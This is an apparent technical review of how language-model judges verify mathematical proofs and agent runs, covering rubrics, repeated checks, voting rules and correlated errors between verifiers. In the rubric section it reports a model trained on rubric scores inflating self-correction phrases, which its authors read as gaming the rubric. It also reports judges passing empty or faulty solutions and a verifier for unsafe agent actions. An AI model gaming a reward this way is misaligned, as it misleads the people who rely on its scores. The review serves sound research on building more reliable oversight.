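A judge normally returns a single score for each criterion, which discards information about its confidence. Suppose it scores two solutions from 1 to 5. It assigns a score of 5 a probability of 60% for the first solution and 90% for the second, with the remaining probability on 4. An ordinary judge returns the more likely score, so the solutions tie at 5.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use the expected score instead, which is 4.6 for the first solution and 4.9 for the second. They then average over several criteria and several repeats:

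R = (1 / CK) Σ p(g) · g

Here C is the number of criteria, K is the number of repeats and p(g) is the probability the judge assigns to score g. The sum runs over all scores, criteria and repeats.

In one example, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. One attempt was correct. In the other, the agent never properly checked its output against the original query. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the two attempts 100 times. With ordinary scores from 1 to 5, it preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. With expected scores on the same scale, it was right 69 times and wrong 31 times, and with 20 score levels it was right 77 times. Expected scores replaced ties with preferences that were often wrong, but if a tie counts as half a success, the total still rose from 56 to 69, and to 77 with 20 levels.

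The main tests used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a command line. The judge saw a successful and a failed run of the same task, and Kwok and colleagues measured accuracy as how often it scored the successful run higher. They divided correctness into three criteria: whether the run met the requirements, whether the output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of errors. Accuracy was 75.2% to 76.4% with any single criterion, and averaging the scores on all three raised it to 78.3%.

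In a separate test, raising the number of repeats from 1 to 16 increased accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. (The paper's overview gives 77.4% and attributes the gain to the number of score levels, but its section on repeated evaluation makes clear that the test varied the number of repeats.) Three different criteria thus did about as well as 16 repeats. But they also need three times as many calls as one criterion, so some of their two-point advantage over the best single criterion may come from the extra calls.

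All these figures are for whole runs, in which a failure often leaves an error message or a missing file. An invalid inference in a proof leaves no such trace, so the gain from separate criteria could be smaller for proofs, or larger if the criteria direct the judge to gaps it would otherwise overlook. In the test closest to judging steps, the verifier chose an agent's next action. On TauBench, which simulates customer service, the share of completed tasks rose from 48.7% with one candidate action per step to 55.7% with nine. This shows that the chosen actions were more useful, but it doesn't show that the verifier could recognise unsound reasoning.

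Expected scores also require token probabilities, which the public interfaces of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 do not provide. Kwok and colleagues worked around this by having GPT-5.5 write the analysis and Gemini 2.5 Flash turn it into a score. With a single evaluation, this pair reached 80.1%, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores.

### Marking schemes and reference proofs

Qu and colleagues have the more direct evidence for proofs. They tried five grading prompts from earlier work with gpt-oss-20b on 438 proofs that people had already marked. Before comparing the marks, they subtracted each grader's average for the problem, so being equally generous to every proof of a problem did not count as error. The average error ranged from 1.57 points for the worst prompt to 1.21 for the best.

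Two of the prompts differed mainly in whether they told the grader to follow the marking scheme or to treat it as advice. Telling the grader to follow it reduced the error from 1.43 to 1.21. This is a little surprising, because strict marking should penalise valid proofs that take an unexpected route. Perhaps such proofs were rare in the sample, which covered only 22 problems. Or perhaps treating the scheme as advice mostly led the grader to credit arguments that only resembled the right ones.

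Adding a reference proof to the marking scheme did not help. On a second set of proofs, the error of gpt-oss-20b rose from 1.19 to 1.26, and that of gpt-oss-120b from 1.16 to 1.24. A reference proof might distract a grader that already has a list of what to look for. But the marks treated as correct came from Gemini 3 Pro, not from people, so the test shows only that the reference moved the smaller graders' marks slightly further from Gemini's. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the marking schemes, so an error in a scheme could easily have affected both sets of marks without showing up as a disagreement.

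### Writing better rubrics automatically

Someone who has a model write a rubric can check its criteria by trying them on sample answers. Rubricon does this for open-ended questions in fields such as law, finance and health. GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics for a question, and a smaller model applies them to answers from a strong model and a weak one. For each criterion, the system computes

edge = pass rate of the strong model − pass rate of the weak model

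and keeps the draft with the highest average edge. It then looks for gaps. In the most productive stage, a model deliberately writes bad answers that the rubric might fail to penalise, a second model lists their defects, and these become new criteria. Finally, the system deletes criteria with an edge below −0.1, along with any that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy.

Tkachenko and colleagues at Handshake AI compared each generated rubric with one that experts had written by using both to rank answers from eight models. The average rank correlation was 0.359 for the first drafts and rose to 0.395 after criteria were added, for a total of 31 per rubric. Pruning them to 27 raised it to 0.408, and a second round of additions and pruning raised it to 0.428. So removing criteria can improve a rubric, but even the final versions produced rankings that agreed only loosely with those from the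 experts' rubrics.

The edge test could cause trouble in mathematics. A weak model that only calculates examples never makes a claim about every n, so it cannot fail the criterion that exposes step 2. A stronger model that attempts a general proof sometimes fails it. The criterion would then have a negative edge, and the system might delete it because it catches a mistake that only stronger models make.

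Weir and colleagues built their rubrics by showing Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed solutions with the correct answers and having it describe what went wrong. This produced about 250 errors per subject, each with a keyword. To judge a new solution, a model first selects the relevant keywords and then checks only the errors under them, which also leaves fewer chances for a false alarm. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the rubric raised the detection rate in software engineering, contest maths and chemical engineering. The judge also accepted fewer correct solutions, so overall accuracy generally improved by less than the detection rate.

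They also used the checklist in a reward for training Qwen3-4B on contest maths. The trained model solved 15.2% of the test problems, compared with 10.5% after training with a plain judge and 16.1% after training with the true answers. The judge was a small model, Amazon Nova Lite. A stronger model had written the checklist with access to the correct answers, so much of the benefit may come from knowledge that the judge lacked. The rubric reward also worked best when combined with a penalty on very short reasoning, which makes it harder to attribute the gain over the plain judge to the rubric alone.

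Writing the rubric separately from the check can also help. In *SCOUT*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a verifier that looks for unsafe actions in completed runs of computer-using agents and can inspect the computer afterwards. The verifier's F1 score on unsafe runs was 75.4 when GPT-5.6 Terra wrote the rubric in a separate call without tools, but 53.1 when it wrote the rubric in the same prompt as the inspection. This is probably because a model with tools starts investigating before it has thought about what could be wrong. Two other verifier models showed a similar gap, but it shrank to about four points on runs by a smaller agent.

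### How rubrics fail

The simplest way a rubric can fail is by omitting a criterion. Xie and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash review 51,583 of the rubric items GPT-5 wrote, and it rated 98% of them valid, but the review did not cover items GPT-5 had left out. The average rubric names only 1.3 pitfalls. If a solution contains a different mistake, no item covers it, and the judge will notice only if the mistake also spoils one of the expected steps. Also telling the judge to report any other error would be a sensible backstop, though it brings back the open-ended question that the rubric was meant to replace.

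Marking schemes can also penalise valid proofs that their author did not expect. A scheme for the f(40) question might require the factorisation 40 × 41 + 41 = 41². A solution that divides 1681 by one prime after another until it reaches 41 is equally valid but doesn't contain that step. The solutions with correct answers that Xie and colleagues reviewed met only 74.2% of the items for expected steps. Some of the unmet items will be steps that the model skipped or got wrong, but others may be steps that a valid alternative didn't need. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's own solutions may leave out some valid approaches.

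Some rubric criteria reward visible effort. A bonus for checking a result in a second way is reasonable, but a model can earn it by writing more checks, even if they find nothing. After training with a single total score from the rubric, Qwen3-8B's average number of self-correction phrases per solution rose from 0.9 to 25.4. Xie and colleagues interpret this increase as gaming of the rubric. Step-by-step rewards reduced the average to 14.8.

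The evidence for that is mixed. On a broader measure of looping that also counts repeated headings or paragraphs, the untrained model looped more often (56.8%) than the one trained with a single total (48.1%). The paper also doesn't report the figure for a model trained only on final answers. Reinforcement learning often makes solutions longer even without a bonus for checking, so the rubric may not be the main cause.

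A rubric with eight criteria does not provide eight independent opinions if the same model judges them all. The criterion "the algebra is correct" would probably not have stopped Qwen3-8B from passing the bandages line. Xie and colleagues had their judge assess ten solutions ten times each, and its verdicts on the rubric items agreed with one another 98.3% of the time. Yet the same judge disagreed with the human reviewers on about one item in ten. Most of those disagreements would therefore persist if the judge were asked again.

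## Does asking the same verifier many times help?

Language models generate text partly at random, so a judge can accept a proof on one run and reject it on the next, even with the same prompt. If a judge accepts step 2 of the f(n) example on seven runs out of ten, a few more runs will probably expose the error. But if it always accepts 31 confirmed cases as a proof, more runs won't expose the error.

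Asking the same verifier many times can average out random errors, which appear in only some runs, but it can't fix systematic errors, which recur in every run. Most real mistakes are somewhere in between. A verifier has a different chance of catching each faulty proof, and its detection rate is the average of those chances. Two verifiers with the same detection rate can therefore gain very different amounts from repetition.

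### Nine checks instead of one

Suppose a check detects a faulty proof 30% of the time and rejects a sound one 3% of the time, and someone runs it nine times on each proof. Under majority rule, at least five of the nine runs have to reject. If the runs are independent, the chance of that for a faulty proof is

Σ C(9, k) · 0.3ᵏ · 0.7⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5 to 9, which is about 0.10

So nine checks with majority rule detect fewer errors than one check. A majority vote amplifies whichever verdict is more common, and here a check usually accepts a faulty proof. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns of a similar effect in panels of different LLM judges, where adding judges that share blind spots can make the panel more likely to accept a wrong answer.

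The any-reject rule catches many more faulty proofs. The probability that all nine runs miss a faulty proof is 0.7⁹, so the rule catches 1 − 0.7⁹ = 96% of them, but it also rejects 1 − 0.97⁹ = 24% of sound proofs.

These figures apply when every faulty proof is equally hard to catch. Suppose instead that the model never detects the error in half of them and detects it 60% of the time in the rest. A single check still detects 30% on average. Any-reject over nine runs detects 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁹), or about 50%, and more runs will not raise that. Majority rule does slightly better than a single check, because the detectable errors now get more rejections than acceptances.

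| Rule | Detection if the check sees every error 30% of the time | Detection if it sees half of them 60% of the time and half never | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 30% | 30% | 3% |
| Majority of nine | 10% | 37% | almost 0% |
| At least two rejections in nine | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| Any-reject over nine | 96% | 50% | 24% |

The difference matters most when sound proofs are rare. If one proof in ten is sound, 87% of the proofs that a single check accepts are wrong. Running the check nine times and rejecting a proof if any run rejects it lowers that to 32% if every error is equally visible, but only to 86% if half of them are invisible. In that case the eight extra checks barely help, because the rule discards a quarter of the sound proofs and still accepts half of the faulty ones.

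A developer can tell the two cases apart by measuring detection after one, two and three runs. If all errors are equally visible, any-reject would detect 30%, 51% and 66% of them. If half are invisible, it would detect 30%, 42% and 47%, and further runs would add little.

False alarms can also be random or systematic. The 24% figure applies if the check is equally likely to wrongly object to any sound proof. If it objects to the same few proofs every time, repeating it flags far fewer sound proofs.

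### One objection is enough

Huang and colleagues, who call the any-reject rule "pessimistic verification", tested three versions of it:

- The simple version checks the whole proof n times.
- The vertical version cuts the proof into chunks of a few lines and runs one check per chunk, with an instruction to look closely at that part.
- The progressive version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. It stops as soon as a check finds an error, so it doesn't waste detailed checks on proofs with obvious mistakes.

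On 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, the score for majority voting hardly changed as the number of votes grew, while the score of the simple version kept rising. This makes sense if the model notices many errors only occasionally. If it notices an error in about one run out of four, a majority of runs will rarely reject the proof, but at least one run in eight probably will.

The progressive version did best overall. With GPT-5-mini as the verifier and up to seven checks per proof, balanced F1 rose from 0.780 to 0.849, but the acceptance rate on correct proofs fell from 0.923 to 0.857. These figures imply that the detection rate for flawed proofs rose from about 68% to 84%.

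That is a substantial gain, but much smaller than independent checks would give. Over the three rounds, GPT-5-mini reads most errors three times: in the whole proof, in a half and in a quarter. If each reading had an independent 68% chance of finding an error, three readings would find 97% of the errors, and even two would find 89%. So GPT-5-mini probably missed many of the remaining errors systematically. Some of them may also be too small for it to count as errors, since the benchmark labels any proof with less than full marks as faulty. False alarms also rose less than they would with independent checks, from 8% to 14% instead of 21%.

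Many of those apparent false alarms were correct rejections. Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that the benchmark labelled correct but that verifiers had rejected, covering Gemini 3 Pro and three other verifiers.

| Verifier | Critical error | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

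For the three stronger models, any-reject therefore rejects fewer sound proofs than the benchmark suggests. Qwen3-30B-A3B's false alarms really are baseless, and under this rule a single one is enough to reject a proof. The samples are small, and the reviewers had to start from the verifier's objection, which may have made it more convincing than if they had first read the proof without it.

The team also used the rule to improve proofs. Gemini 3 Pro attempted the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and revised each proof in response to the objections. It scored 13 points out of 42 without verification and 17 with twelve whole-proof checks per round. With progressive checks it scored 22 and used a quarter fewer tokens than with the whole-proof checks. Four of the five points gained over whole-proof checks came from one problem, so this is only weak evidence that closer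 checks work better than repeated ones.

Other researchers now use any-reject routinely. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) have GPT-5.6 Luna review each solution eight times against a reference, and they accept the solution only if no review finds a substantive error. If each review had an independent 3% false alarm rate, this rule would reject 22% of sound solutions. That is tolerable for their purpose, comparing models, because it probably lowers every model's score by a similar proportion.

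### Checking the objections

A verifier's baseless objections do little harm if something catches them before they affect the result. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained both to write proofs and to verify them. It adds a second check, called meta-verification, which judges whether the problems the verifier reports are real. The DeepSeek team credits this with removing most of the invented problems. The system also runs 64 independent verifications on each candidate proof, according to Huang and colleagues, so a single olympiad problem can take thousands of model calls. By using more computation for verification, the team could also label hard-to-verify proofs without human annotators and use them to train the verifier further.

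In the nine-run example, suppose a second check confirms 90% of the real errors that the first check reports and dismisses 80% of the baseless objections. Each run then detects 27% of faulty proofs and rejects 0.6% of sound ones. Over nine runs, any-reject detects 94% of faulty proofs instead of 96%, and rejects 5% of sound proofs instead of 24%. This works only if the second check can recognise baseless objections. If the same model does both jobs, it may confirm a problem it invented. The second check also can't recover an error that no run reported.

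*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports a test of a similar design, OSVerify, in which a proposer suggests possible errors and a validator judges them. The test used gpt-oss-120b and allowed each method to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. The table shows the percentage of invalid proofs each method detected under that limit.

| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
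|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment | 0 | 54.4 | 0 |
| 16 votes | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

A zero means that the only way to stay under the limit was to accept everything. Voting helps a lot here, although it did not help Huang and colleagues, probably because the threshold can be adjusted. A single verdict leaves no choice about how strict to be, but 16 verdicts give a count from 0 to 16, and the cut-off can be set wherever the false alarm limit allows. In the nine-run example, requiring two rejections instead of five raised detection from 10% to 80% with no more false alarms than a single check. The exact percentages are fragile because each set has only 35 to 50 valid proofs. The limit therefore allows only one or two false alarms, and one more could change the cut-off.

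### Giving the verifier less to read

Repetition leaves the verifier with the same text each time. Barkallah and colleagues change the text first. Their method, pseudo-formalization, borrows the structure of a formal proof but keeps ordinary language:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a set of blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. It can then compare the result with the original and repair any differences.
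2. The model checks each block separately. It sees the block's premises and the statements of any other blocks that the argument uses, and it assumes that those statements are true.
3. A calibrator, another call to the model, reads all the objections and decides which of them count, following written instructions on how strict to be.
4. The whole process runs k times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

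In the f(n) example, step 2 would become a block with the premise "f(n) is prime for n = 0 to 30", the conclusion "f(n) is prime for every n" and no argument connecting them. This would make it much harder for a judge to accept the step just because the 31 values are correct.

Barkallah and colleagues describe an error in a solution to a 2024 olympiad problem. An earlier result showed that a set can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma treated this as proof that all the nonzero elements have the same sign, which is a much stronger claim. The verifier caught the error with the two statements side by side in one block. The blocks also stayed about the same size however long the proof was, which matters because language models tend to do worse as their input gets longer.

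Barkallah and colleagues compared pseudo-formalization with the same model used as an ordinary judge. They measured the detection rate and precision, the share of a method's objections that match a known error. On Hard2Verify, with GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, both methods found around 90% of the faulty steps, but pseudo-formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. At the level of whole proofs, pseudo-formalization detected many more faulty proofs, but its precision was not consistently better.

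Errors in published papers were harder to find. The team collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of these errors. Pseudo-formalization missed fewer and also raised fewer objections that matched no known error. Some of those objections may have been right, since authors don't list every mistake they fix.

The clearest sign of systematic error comes from the AI-written proofs of research problems, though the sample was only 24 errors reported by referees. A single pass by GPT-5.5 found 13 of them (54%), and running that judge more times added almost nothing. A single run of pseudo-formalization found 16 (66%) at about the same precision (0.77 against 0.76), and further runs found one more (71%). To save money, the team translated each proof only once and reused the translation in every run, so repeated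 runs could not find errors that the translation had hidden. GPT-5.5 also decided which objections matched the referees' errors, which adds further uncertainty.

The team then removed parts of the method, on Hard2Verify. Every reduced version did worse than the full one:

- Without the comparison between the translation and the original, the method still beat the ordinary judge.
- The same was true when the model checked the translated proof in a single call instead of block by block. So some of the benefit comes simply from rewriting the proof with explicit premises.
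- Using the objections directly, without the calibrator, also lowered performance.
- So did judging the original steps one at a time, whether or not the model could see the rest of the solution.

The last result fits earlier work at NVIDIA. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had a model split each proof into steps and accepted the proof only if the model judged every step correct. The accepted proofs were more often right, but the method rejected so many valid ones that overall accuracy fell. The any-reject rule has many chances to raise a false alarm on a long proof, just as it does with a long rubric. Pseudo-formalization has the same weakness in principle, which is presumably why it needs the calibrator.

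### Repeated grades

Many graders return a mark instead of a verdict. In the olympiad study by Ospanov and colleagues, each model received the marking scheme and a reference solution, graded each solution 16 times from 0 to 7, and had its most frequent grade taken as final. The table shows how far the models' grades were above or below the experts' on average, over 48 solutions. The last column shows the results for MABGrader, an alternative method the team designed.

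| Grader | One grade | Majority of 16 | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.35 | +1.38 | +0.34 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +2.24 | +2.15 | +0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.73 | +1.81 | −0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.60 |

Three of the four models graded too generously, and voting did not correct this. Across all models in the study, taking the majority vote of 16 grades improved agreement with the experts by about 5% over a single grade.

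The two studies repeated their checks in different ways, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Huang and colleagues. One difference is temperature, a setting that controls how often a model departs from its most probable next word. Huang and colleagues set it to 1.0. Ospanov and colleagues set it to 0.1, which makes repeated answers very similar, and they attribute the small gains from voting partly to this. The other difference is the rule for combining the results. Under majority voting, a flawed proof that gets 7 on twelve runs and 3 on the other four still gets 7. The equivalent of any-reject would be to take the lowest grade, which would make the grading less generous but would also lower some grades that were already right.

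The rule for combining runs probably matters more than the temperature, since Huang and colleagues found majority voting ineffective even at a temperature of 1.0. A higher temperature makes it more likely that at least one run detects the error, but under majority voting that has no effect on the verdict unless most runs detect it.

MABGrader changes the question instead of repeating it. The model first writes the best case it can for each of the eight possible grades. Then, acting as a judge, it scores how fair one of these justifications is, over 16 rounds. The method treats the grades like slot machines with unknown payouts, a standard problem in statistics called a multi-armed bandit. In each round it picks the grade with the highest value of

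average fairness so far + c · √(2 ln t / N)

Here t is the round number, N is how many times the method has already picked that grade, and c sets how strongly it favours grades it has rarely tried. The method tries each grade once in the first eight rounds, then mostly picks the plausible ones.

The method makes a generous grader consider the case for a low mark, which it might never do on its own. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. But Qwen3.5-27B went from nearly two points too generous to one point too harsh, so the method can replace one bias with another. It also needs a marking scheme and a reference solution, so it can't be used for new mathematics.

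Different prompts can have a similar effect. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small models can detect the vast majority of errors when a set of prompts tells them to try different strategies. A model that misses an error under one prompt may therefore catch it under another. However, prompts written to find errors rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, so a second search was needed to find prompts that would also accept correct ones.

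Averaging helps when a grader is erratic. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi et al., 2026) compared several graders' marks with human marks on 90 proofs.

| Grader | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|
| Nemotron, one grade | 0.563 |
| Nemotron, mean of five | 0.726 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one grade | 0.742 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one grade | 0.766 |
| Mean of all three graders | 0.803 |

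The Nemotron model here is a small open model with 30 billion parameters. When it graded each proof once, its grade was far from the human mark on about 8 of the 90 proofs. Averaging five grades per proof made it almost as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A standard formula gives an idea of how much further averaging could go. If the random part of each grade is independent, and c is the correlation between two grades of the same proof, then the mean of k grades has a correlation with human marks of

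r(k) = r(1) · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

Nemotron's two figures imply that c is about 0.5. Ten grades would then give a correlation of about 0.76, and an unlimited number just under 0.80. Most of the possible gain comes from the first five grades. Similarly, when Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues used average verdicts to pick the best of several proofs, results stopped improving beyond 32 judgments per proof.

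Correlation also can't reveal a constant bias, because a grader that adds two points to every proof has the same correlation with human grades as before. So Nemotron's improvement doesn't show that averaging would have corrected the overly generous grading that Ospanov and colleagues found.

### Mistakes that survive every run

Some mistakes recur even with a strong model and a high temperature. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues asked GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, to judge 48 proofs that a weaker model had written for two hard problems from the 2025 US olympiad. GPT-5 accepted seven, all of which had critical errors. Neither taking a majority vote over five judgments nor supplying a correct solution fixed this. An any-reject rule, which rejects a proof if any run rejects it, might have stopped some of the seven, since a majority vote of five accepts a proof even if two runs reject it.

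*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) ran three ordinary judging set-ups repeatedly on 21 proofs at a temperature of 1.0. All three kept accepting some of the same invalid proofs and rejecting some of the same valid ones. The valid proofs were rejected for gaps that did not exist or for leaving standard conventions unstated. More runs would not fix either kind of error, and any-reject, which rejects a proof if any run rejects it, would make the false rejections permanent.

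The same paper's own step-by-step verifier found the flaw in all ten invalid proofs and accepted eight of the eleven valid ones. It gave the same verdict on every run, even for the three valid proofs it did not accept, so consistency shows only that a verifier's errors are not random.

In an extreme case, some of the solutions Nemotron graded contained no mathematics, because the model meant to write them had just repeated the problem for around 100,000 characters. One of Nemotron's explanations described such a solution as "a complete, rigorous synthetic geometry proof". Nemotron gave these solutions 7 out of 7 on all five runs, so the mean grade was also 7.

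Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same solutions 0, which revealed the problem. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues added a rule that only Gemini 3.1 Pro's grade counts when Nemotron's grade is the highest and the three graders differ by at least four points. The rule applied to 53 of 7,199 solutions. On the 90 proofs with human marks, it lowered the correlation from 0.802 to 0.770, but none of those proofs was empty, so its benefit could not appear there.

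## How independent are the errors of different verifiers?

A second model helps most when it catches errors that the first one misses every time, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with the empty solutions. If both models miss the same errors, adding the second helps little more than running the first again.

Two good verifiers agree on most steps simply because both are usually right, so their overall agreement doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes. What matters is conditional independence: for someone who already knows whether a step is sound, one verdict gives no further information about the other. Among faulty steps, this means

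P(both accept) = P(A accepts) × P(B accepts)

and the same has to hold among sound steps. If two verifiers each miss 30% of faulty steps and are conditionally independent, both miss only 9%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, both miss 30%.

Two verifiers' mistakes can be correlated even if the verifiers have nothing in common, because some errors are harder to notice than others. Suppose obvious and subtle errors are equally common, and each verifier independently misses 10% of the obvious ones and 50% of the subtle ones. Each verifier misses 30% of all errors, so if their misses were independent overall, both would miss 9%. Instead, both miss (0.1² + 0.5²) / 2 = 13%. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, therefore compare models only on tasks of the same difficulty. That is the right comparison for finding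 out whether two models resemble each other, but the cause of the correlation doesn't matter to someone combining their verdicts, because 13% of the errors get past both verifiers either way.

### From Condorcet's theorem to effective votes

In 1785, Nicolas de Condorcet proved the first jury theorem, which shows how many weak judges can make one strong judge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry, the theorem assumes that a group chooses between two options by majority vote, that each member is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and that the members' votes are independent. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches 1. If p is 70%, the majority is right 90% of the time with nine voters and 98% with 25.

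For step verifiers, both assumptions are doubtful. A verifier that detects fewer than half of the faulty steps is not competent in Condorcet's sense on those steps, which is why majority rule did so badly in the nine-run example. The independence assumption is the bigger problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" among human voters too, and prove from more realistic premises that large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

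A formula from survey statistics shows how much correlation costs. Let each of k verifiers have an error indicator, which is 1 if its verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let v be the variance of each indicator and φ the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average is

(1/k²) · [kv + k(k − 1)φv] = v · (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

The term kv comes from the individual votes, and the other term from the k(k − 1) ways of pairing each vote with a different one. An average of n independent votes would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

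n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The k votes count as k independent votes when φ = 0 and as one vote when φ = 1. Some pairs of judges in a real panel are more correlated than others, so researchers use the mean correlation as φ. Kohli measured a mean of 0.391 across nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which gives n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same mean correlation cannot raise n above 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here.

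### Nine judges on four datasets

Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. On MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three datasets, and Kohli took their majority label as correct. On RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two chatbot responses.

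| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

To simulate the panel on the three inference datasets, Kohli estimated how often each judge confuses one label with another, separately for items with high, moderate and low agreement among people. The simulation then drew nine votes per item independently at those rates and took the majority. The simulated judges therefore match the real ones in accuracy on each third of the data, but their errors within each third are independent. On MNLI, the simulated panel would beat the real one by 22 points.

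The real panel was no better than its best member on three datasets and 0.2 points better on the fourth, which is within the noise. Kohli chose the best judge using the same labels that determined its score, which slightly inflates that score, but probably not by enough to explain the 6.5-point difference on SNLI. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

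More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed little of the gap to the independent panel. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the MNLI score from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid-Skene method, which infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, closed about a tenth of the gap on AlphaNLI but lowered the score on MNLI. Weights based on the correlations closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but lowered the score on AlphaNLI.

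Language inference and chatbot preference differ a lot from checking a proof, where a judge can redo a calculation or look for a counterexample. Some of the measured correlation also comes from labels on which annotators disagreed. If 49 people choose one label and 48 choose another, nine judges that all choose the second count as making a shared error. In 22 of the 51 cases where every judge was wrong, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the "correct" label.

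Kohli's comparison with people shows roughly how large this effect is. Ten human labels, drawn at random and independently for each item, amount to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. Because the draws are independent, their correlation must come entirely from differences between items. The formula gives a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16 for the human labels, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models on the same datasets. Contested items therefore explain part of the judges' correlation but probably not most of it. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes.

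Asking the judges to reason before answering raised their mean correlation on MNLI to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Most step verifiers also write out their reasoning, but the result may not carry over to them, because a proof gives them more to work out than a pair of sentences does.

### Does another model family help?

Two other studies let us compare closely related checks with more distant ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling e-commerce data, measures the errors of 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compares repeated answers from one strong model with answers from different models of similar accuracy. The last column of the table gives the result of the effective-votes formula for nine checks with the given correlation.

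| Source of the votes | Study | Error correlation | Effective votes from nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers from one model | Chen | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| Different models of similar accuracy | Chen | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| Judges within one family | *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 1.7 |
| Judges from different families | *SynthAVE* | 0.34 | 2.4 |
| Judges within one family | Kohli | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Judges from different families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |

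The studies use different tasks, so correlations can be safely compared only within a study. Switching to another model reduced the correlation between errors far more than asking the same model again, while the benefit of switching developers ranged from clear to almost none. In Kohli's data, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model audits the evidence for and against a claim before code derives a verdict. Using an auditor from another model family made the system's errors no more independent of a single judge's.

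One reason is that strong models increasingly make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from more than 350 models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another, compared with 33% and 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models with neither in common. Models sold under different brands can also be closely related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of cases, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them.

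This measure doesn't apply directly to verdicts on steps. A verifier that only accepts or rejects a step can be wrong about it in only one way, so two wrong verdicts on the same step always agree. The finding is more relevant to whether a verifier shares errors with the model that wrote the solution. If both believe that 31 prime values prove a claim about every n, the model will write step 2 and the verifier will accept it.

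When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer. It marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A 2025 study by Tsui, which Han cites in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), found a similar problem when models checked their own work. Across 14 open models, an average of 64.5% of errors remained, although the models caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

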